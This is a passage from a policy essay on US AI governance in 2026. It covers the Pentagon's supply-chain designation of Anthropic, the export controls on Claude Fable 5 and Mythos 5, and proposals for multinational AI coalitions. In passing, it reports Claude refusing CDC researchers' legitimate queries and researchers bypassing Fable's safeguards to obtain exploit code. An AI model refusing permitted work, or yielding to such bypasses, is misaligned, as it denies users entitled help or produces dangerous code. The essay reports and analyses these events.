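On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

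Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures in March. It explained that Hegseth's ban would exclude a defence contractor that used Claude only for its customer-service chatbot, and that the government had never applied the supply-chain label to a domestic company.

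Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, using two laws. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close". The government continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

### Two courts and two answers

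Each law sent the dispute to a different court, and the two courts disagreed about what the designation was for.

| | Title 10, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
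| Effect | Permanent injunction | Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but she objected to the punishment, which she called an "empty invocation of national security". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it still wanted to work productively with the government.

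According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that a supplier could be a risk under FASCSA without any hostile intent. The court did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA, like the other law, required malicious intent.

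Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its public advocacy. The majority found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief for the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant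 legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the petition still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Courts and companies as checks

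Courts acted quickly and independently at first. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The final California ruling ended the broadest measures, including the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. But any one legal ground is enough to keep a company excluded, so the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes.

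Judges also tend to defer to the executive in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict. A race for a decisive lead could keep the country in near-wartime conditions for years.

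Anthropic showed that a company can refuse the Pentagon even at the risk of heavy losses. But OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, so the refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

The dispute may also discourage other companies. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations urged the court to reconsider. They argued that no company could honour its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Supporters of the designation can answer that military suppliers should not expect to keep such safeguards without the government's consent.

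One case cannot show how well these checks would work under a decisive lead. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and the court record does not establish that it planned mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could sue because the dispute was public and it had a business to protect, while a company inside a secret national project might have neither advantage. The government also had other good suppliers and faced no immediate emergency that only Claude could solve. If Claude had been years ahead of other models, Anthropic would have had more bargaining power, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to take control of it.

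### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Human refusal to follow illegal orders would matter less if AI systems could refuse them too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. Agents would have legal duties without necessarily having rights. The paper warns that the alternative is "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their users and commit crimes for them. Its particular concern is agents that exercise government power.

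An AI could refuse to commit clear crimes, such as firing on peaceful protesters or deleting evidence that a court had ordered an agency to keep. Deciding what to refuse is harder when the government's own lawyers have approved an action. In August 2002 the Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully use harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, and the department withdrew its main legal memo two years later. An AI that deferred to official legal advice would have complied, but overruling that advice would have meant acting as a judge and applying whatever view of the law its developer had trained into it.

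A workable compromise might be for AI to refuse plainly illegal orders, obey the courts, and log disputed cases in records the agency could not delete. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a new obstacle. If a model's refusals can count as a supply-chain risk, a developer that builds in such limits voluntarily may lose its government business. Congress would probably have to require the limits for every supplier.

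### Sharing control and keeping competitors

If the branches of government shared control of the most powerful AI systems, a president could not direct them alone. Amodei's proposal to give judges an off switch is one version of this. Giving Congress a share of control would be legally harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. A law could more easily require a judge's approval before an agency used AI to search Americans' data, because judges already approve search warrants and a special court has reviewed foreign-intelligence surveillance since 1978. That court rarely turned down applications in its first decades, though, and usually heard only the government's side.

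Competition among developers offers a different kind of protection. It prevents one company from holding all the best AI, and inspectors could use a rival's model to look for hidden loyalties. But it also weakens a company's refusal, because the government needs only one of several interchangeable suppliers to accept, whereas a few soldiers can stop a plan by refusing. If each of five suppliers had an independent 80 percent chance of turning down an improper request, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8^5, or about one in three. Competition therefore works best alongside a law that sets the same limits for every company.

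### What is law in late 2026

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these protections. The closest attempt on surveillance was a bill the House of Representatives passed in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it is an internal policy that a defense secretary can rewrite. Older laws still apply, including the Fourth Amendment and the restrictions on using troops for domestic policing, although Congress wrote those restrictions with human soldiers in mind.

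California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers. It regulates companies, so it does little to limit the president.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the same limitation. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would choose someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may help prevent accidents or abuse by company executives, but it places no duty on the government. A company could also hesitate to refuse an improper request from the administration that oversees the accord.

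### How AI could strengthen oversight

AI could also help the people who check the executive. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 29 applications for secret surveillance warrants. Four had no supporting file, and he found errors or unsupported claims in all the other 25. His staff could review only a sample, but AI could compare every application with the evidence before a judge saw it. Congressional committees and small newsrooms could use AI to search millions of documents they now have too few people to read.

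AI systems might even refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and only a few of those present refused to take part or tried to stop the killing. An AI would not act out of fear or anger, and it could report what happened without risking its career. But every copy would follow the same instructions, which is dangerous if someone changes them. The benefit depends on who controls those instructions, and on whether Congress and the courts get good models and access to the government's records before the executive branch gets far ahead of them.

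Supporters of an American lead can also argue that a secure country is less likely to concentrate power. Democracies have often done so out of fear. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the forced removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. If the United States were comfortably ahead of China, a president would have a weaker case for emergency powers or a single secret AI project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, US military spending fell from over 5 percent of GDP to about 3 percent by the end of the 1990s.

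But the United States could lead one rival in AI and still fear other threats. It had no military equal in 2001, yet the president authorised warrantless wiretapping less than a month after the September 11 attacks. A similar shock during an AI lead would give a president the same reasons to act, with far more capable surveillance already in place.

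## Whether partner states could restrain the United States

The checks inside the United States mainly protect Americans. A partner government, such as the Dutch or Japanese government, has no vote in US elections and few ways to enforce an American promise in US courts. Under the fourth condition, it has to trust that the United States will share what it promised and will not use the partner's dependence to coerce it. Britain had to place the same trust in the United States during the Second World War.

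### The Quebec Agreement and the 1946 Act

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised never to use atomic weapons against the other, and to get the other's consent before using them against anyone else or passing on information about them. British scientists then joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that their collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries chose to end it.

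These promises were secret and depended on the men who made them. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, US officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park agreement, which was filed among naval papers. Truman signed a new pledge of "full and effective" cooperation that November. The following April he told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that it did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 then made it a crime to share most atomic information, with no exception for Britain. Its Senate sponsor, Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement.

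None of this broke US law. The Senate had never approved the wartime promises, and in US courts a later Act of Congress overrides even a treaty. The 1946 Act was also liberal in one respect, because it moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. It still broke a promise abroad, which shows that a country can be liberal without being rule-bound. Legislators answer to their own voters, and British scientists could not vote against McMahon.

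Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Full nuclear cooperation with the United States resumed only in July 1958, after a 12-year break. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress changed the law to allow closer sharing with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Britain regained access largely because it had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without American help.

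### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government cut off its partners much faster in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

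The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

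According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to all foreigners, including allies' citizens, except lawful US residents. Britain and Singapore got no exemption, though both had signed the Pax Silica declaration six months earlier.

Harvard Law Review calls the legal basis for the controls "novel and uncertain". Technology is normally exported when it leaves the country or a foreigner receives it, but Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department could reply that access makes distillation possible, but its rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code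 from it. One company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

### The stated reason and the end of the controls

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated.

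In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave the government's public explanation to a House committee. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The US government could therefore cut off its allies without the agreement of the State Department, which manages relations with them.

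The order has a reasonable defence. Officials had just learned of a possible way around the safeguards on a model with hundreds of millions of potential users, and a short suspension would do much less harm than a successful attack on a bank or power grid. An exemption for allies might also have left the model open to attackers using allied accounts. These reasons don't explain why Americans could have kept their access, but export law gave the department power over foreigners' access and no equally quick way to stop Americans.

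Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major US firms and government agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too, so a British engineer at a listed American company regained access before the British government could rely on having it. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its international partners.

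By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to detect security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. According to Spencer Fane, the department reserved the right in its letter to bring the controls back, but set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

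The order is weaker evidence of bad faith than the 1946 Act, because the United States had not promised its allies access to these models and demanded nothing from them in return for restoring it. Amodei's coalition terms may not have prevented the order, since beyond free trade in chips and chipmaking equipment they offer members only a general aim of spreading AI's economic benefits. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates his essay to 11 June, the day before the order. It concludes that a company cannot expect an exemption for aligning itself with Washington, and allied governments could draw the same conclusion.

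### How allied governments reacted

Reports conflict on whether Britain sought an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for one, and that a source close to Trump saw "zero chance" of success. Starmer's spokesman denied any such request, according to *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), on the Russian site vc.ru. The same article cites a US official who thought exemptions would make no sense, even for G7 allies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) quotes the administration's case as "America making sure the technology is protected."

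Britain received no exemption, even though its AI Security Institute had tested both models for safety before their release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister reminding the House of Lords of this testing and pointing to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was conciliatory towards Washington, saying "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but he thought countries would be at fault if they did not diversify (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how far behind the frontier the country could acceptably fall. The digital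 ministry replied that access to frontier models was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

G7 leaders were meeting in France that week. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters, several delegations had talked to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about access for "trusted partners". Lutnick's letter of 26 June also used the phrase, but the first organisations the letter helped were American.

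### Objecting or leaving

A partner that thinks the United States has broken a commitment can easily object, and the June talks at least gave allies a hearing. But with no court or panel to rule on a complaint, the US government would judge its own conduct. House members also questioned a "significant new application" of export controls in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked about American law and industry, and a partner cannot count on Congress to defend foreign users when their interests differ from American ones.

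A partner can also leave, but these plans make leaving difficult. Amodei wants membership to be very attractive and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear, which puts pressure on countries to join and on members to stay. France could withdraw from NATO's military command in 1966 because it had its own nuclear weapons and kept its place in the alliance. A country that had given up its own AI programme in return for American models would be in a much weaker position.

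European researchers disagree about how to prepare for this. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe needs its own capable models because American ones can become unavailable at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could build anything to match Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen thinks the French company Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough power, which supports Röttger's doubts.

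Röttger's approach seems more realistic for the next few years, because his threats would draw on strengths Europe already has. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, when the company was obeying its own government, so a contract would have to bind Washington as well.

### Withholding chips and machines

Partners' greatest leverage is in the supply chain. The Netherlands could stop sending ASML's machines, and Taiwan could stop shipping chips. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* quotes a British minister describing her government's aim as holding "technologies that no one else can do without".

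Partner states would find it hard to restrain the United States because their measures would work much more slowly than US ones. The June order took effect within hours, while an embargo on chips would leave existing data centres running. Suppose US compute would otherwise double every year. After one year without any new chips, the United States would have half the compute it had planned, and after two years it would have a quarter. After 18 days, the length of the June controls, it would be only about 3 percent short. An embargo on chipmaking machines would take even longer to have an effect, because factories would continue to use the machines they already had.

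The leverage is therefore better suited to a long dispute than a sudden one. It could work well against a leader that has to renew its advantage every year. But the partners would have to hold out under pressure, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company. Each supplier would prefer that another take the risk, and a joint embargo would fail if one of them settled separately.

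The United States has accepted this kind of cost before. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving the work elsewhere. Advanced Dutch lithography machines would be far harder to replace than aircraft parts, so the Netherlands has much more leverage than Turkey had, but it would still have to be willing to use it.

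### Suspending the offender

None of the main alliance proposals contains a rule for suspending a member that breaks its promises to the others. Even O'Keefe's enforceable safety standards do not cover cutting off an ally.

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union is an example of such a rule. Four-fifths of the member governments can find a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the Union's values, which include democracy and the rule of law. If the leaders of all the other members then agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, a qualified majority can suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote. Article 7 does not allow expulsion.

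The EU opened this procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but never suspended either country's rights. Each government promised to veto a finding against the other. Withholding money had more effect. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds under a separate rule that didn't require unanimity, and in 2023 Hungary changed some of its laws on judges to get other EU money released. The pressure worked, as far as it did, because the other members controlled money that Hungary wanted.

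NATO's treaty has no rule for suspending a member. It lets a member leave one year after giving notice to the US government. International law may allow the other parties to suspend a treaty with a state that has seriously breached it, but only if they all agree. To suspend the United States this way, NATO's 31 other members would all have to agree to give up most of the alliance's military power.

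A coalition built around compute would have the same problem, because the threat of suspension weakens as the accused member's share of the compute grows. Suppose that suspension ends all sharing with that member. A country with 2 percent of the coalition's compute would lose access to the other 98 percent, while the remaining members would lose access to only 2 percent. If the United States had 75 percent, it would lose access to 25 percent, while its partners would lose access to 75 percent.

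Partner states have more leverage through their machines, markets and military bases than through their data centres. But if they voted to suspend the United States, the chips in Virginia and Texas would stay there. The suspension rule would only give the other members an agreed procedure for cutting themselves off from most of the coalition's resources.

### What a broken promise costs the leader

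Supporters of a US-led coalition can reply that formal rules matter less than mutual need. The United States needs its partners' supplies and customers, so it has good reason to keep its word even if nobody can punish it. Partners that lose trust in it will buy elsewhere or build their own systems, and a sensible president will want to avoid that.

In the 1940s Britain and the United States bought uranium from the Belgian Congo together, and the American weapons programme wanted Britain's share. The United States also needed Britain's consent before using the bomb. Senators learned of this requirement only in 1947, and some threatened to oppose postwar economic aid unless it ended. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have all the Congo's output for two years in return for limited technical information. It also gave up its right to consent, its only formal say over the weapon, because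 it needed the aid more than the United States needed the ore.

The 2026 case gives the reply more support, since access returned in under three weeks, but it is hard to tell how much the allies contributed. The order also hurt American users and one of the country's most valuable companies, and US organisations regained Mythos first. The official terms for lifting the controls concerned Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with the government, and did not mention allied pressure. A similar order that spared Americans might have lasted longer.

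Being unreliable may hurt the United States more in later years. *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) reports that a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI aims to keep Europe's access to strategically important AI from depending on foreign states. The article compares the June order to US controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the technology was freely available worldwide. If partners can turn to a Chinese or open-weight model that is nearly as good, an unreliable United States will lose customers.

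That restraint weakens as the American lead grows. In June, by Anthropic's own account, a Chinese model could do the work that had alarmed the government, so partners could get that capability elsewhere. A decisive American lead would leave them without a comparable alternative when a broken promise would hurt them most. Their control of chips and machines would last longer, but only until the United States could make its own, which better AI might help it do sooner.

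## Coalition designs that share control

Partner states have little leverage over the United States once the chips, models and engineers are all on American soil. Several proposals try to prevent this by giving others control of some of the hardware, trained models or votes from the start. The proposals differ most in how much a US president could keep after leaving the coalition.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

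Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, warns in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that all of humanity could be in danger if a single democracy controls the most advanced AI and a political upheaval cripples democracy there.

He proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the laboratories, whose only mission would be to defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. The laboratories would share their advances with each other and keep many of them secret from outsiders. If one member country stopped being democratic, the others would still have AI of similar power.

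An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work and set safety standards, and might pool compute and some of the funding. Its rules would forbid members from using the AI for military or economic dominance, whereas Amodei's 2024 entente included military superiority. Bengio does not say how votes should be divided or how much compute each country should hold. The second omission matters more, because a laboratory in Montreal with a copy of an American model could not match the United States if it had only a tenth of the chips to run it on.

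The network would also give up some speed and secrecy. Bengio accepts that a company could probably raise money faster, and every extra laboratory that holds the secrets gives spies another target. He expects the laboratories to make up some of the lost speed by trying different approaches and sharing the results, as academic researchers did in the early years of deep learning.

### A partnership without the United States

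Two years later, Bengio worked with Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) on a plan that does not need the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", pool their chips, researchers and data to build leading models together. Members would govern the project collectively and use as little foreign-owned or foreign-based compute as possible, so a US president would have no vote in it and could seize few of its facilities.

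The partnership would start far behind the United States and China. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the largest computing cluster to reach $20.6 billion. The European Union had committed over €20 billion and planned five centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. One good model therefore looks affordable, but Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up with later models would probably cost much more.

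Their case also relies on talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have left for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return.

The plan gives up the coalition's main aim, because a partnership that starts with about a third of China's compute is unlikely to gain a decisive lead over China. The partnership would still need Nvidia's chips to grow, and Washington could refuse to license them. If it did, the partnership could keep using the chips it already had, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines in return.

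Political support is uncertain too. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a speaker at a Canadian event in June 2026 said Canada lacked the right chips and needed a middle-power coalition to get them. The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit, and Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

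### The US vote in Intelsat

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent for a project that includes the United States and shares control among its members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but brought in allies mainly because a shared system would be a better propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

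Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent, and its share would shrink as countries joined, but never below 50.5 percent. For 14 kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5 percent from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

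In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the United States' vote at 40 percent, however much it used the system. The American company that managed the network handed over that role by 1979. Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969, two years before the Soviet Union started a much smaller rival. It was privatised in 2001.

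The United States kept a promise here that reduced its influence, which is evidence that it doesn't always break such promises. But everyone in the 1964 talks expected its technological advantage to shrink, so it was giving up influence it expected to lose anyway. If AI speeds up AI research, the American advantage could instead have grown by the time members renegotiate. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive lead.

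### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents a detailed plan based on this history, as a work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban leading training runs outside the project.

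The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the rules, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Only countries would vote, in proportion to what they owned. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as which values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

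Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and so the typical leader in a group is safe. If each of the nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting dictatorial power, the chance that at least five did would be below 0.1 percent. But this only helps with decisions that need the founders' consent, because the US has a majority and its leader can make ordinary decisions alone.

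The voting rules have a larger gap, because the partners could never vote to enforce the treaty against the United States. The draft treaty attached to the plan treats enforcement as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the vote, and no proposal can reach two-thirds without the American 52 percent. The draft also leaves out the requirement for six founders to consent. Without it, if unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make even major decisions alone.

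The plan's physical safeguards are stronger than its voting rules. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. But of these safeguards, the draft treaty includes only the even division of compute.

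Forethought expects more bureaucracy and more difficulty keeping secrets than in a purely American project. The United States would also have to accept the limits. Forethought suggests that allies form a bloc beforehand and offer to share costs and guarantee chip supplies, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. It concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close.

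### Spreading ownership of the companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) imagines leaving AI with one or more private companies, probably American, that would sell shares to individuals, funds and governments everywhere. Even China could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them.

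This design requires the least change. Several big AI developers already sell shares to the public, so the design could start without a treaty or much government money. Bostrom also considers it fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live outside the United States. Both are extremely unequal on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. He puts the state project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

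Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class, and the founders might get the most powerful class. Someone who held 0.1 percent of all shares, all in that class, could outvote everybody else if all the other shares carried one vote. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, as well as shares, but founders who want to keep control have a reason to resist.

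His best argument is that Congress can override a treaty, but foreign shareholders can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process and fair compensation.

But a government that seized an AI company could keep the AI if it paid fair compensation. Bostrom himself cites the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux by treaty and then took in 1877. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they still refuse the money because they want the land back.

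### Whether a coalition of democracies is too narrow

Other critics think that sharing control among allies doesn't go far enough. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute by former United Nations official Jordan Ryan, responds to Amodei's June 2026 plan. Ryan argues that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI would harm members and non-members alike. He adds that inspectors would need access wherever the danger was, including in countries the coalition distrusts, and that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

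Ryan models his proposal on the nuclear non-proliferation system, whose inspections apply to rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying advanced AI, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. A body with support beyond any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. It could report on American misuse as readily as Chinese misuse, which none of Amodei's proposed institutions would do.

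Advocates of a coalition can reply that inspections are hardest between countries that trust each other least. Ryan acknowledges that ten years of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, but he takes this as a reason to start early. Cheating may also bring greater gains in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner argued. Allies that already share intelligence could start inspecting one another sooner and admit other countries later.

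Intelsat's history gives this reply some support. The United States kept the talks out of the UN partly because it feared Soviet delays, and it reached an agreement with its allies two years after Congress passed the founding law. But trust between allies is in doubt if the leading member might turn illiberal. Other countries are also organising without the coalition. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026.

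The historian Niall Ferguson would start with the two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) proposes AI arms control, in which the United States and China would use their joint dominance to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He sees much less self-restraint in Washington now than under Truman, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb. He therefore fears that China will act before the American lead becomes dangerous, perhaps by taking control of shipping around Taiwan and, with it, TSMC.

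An agreement of this kind doesn't require a liberal United States, since Washington reached nuclear agreements with a Soviet dictatorship. But both sides must fear what would happen without an agreement. Ferguson points out that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China's present weakness gives it a reason to talk now. Beijing could instead wait until it can bargain as an equal. The agreement also wouldn't protect Americans from their own government or give allied countries a vote.

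### If the United States withdraws

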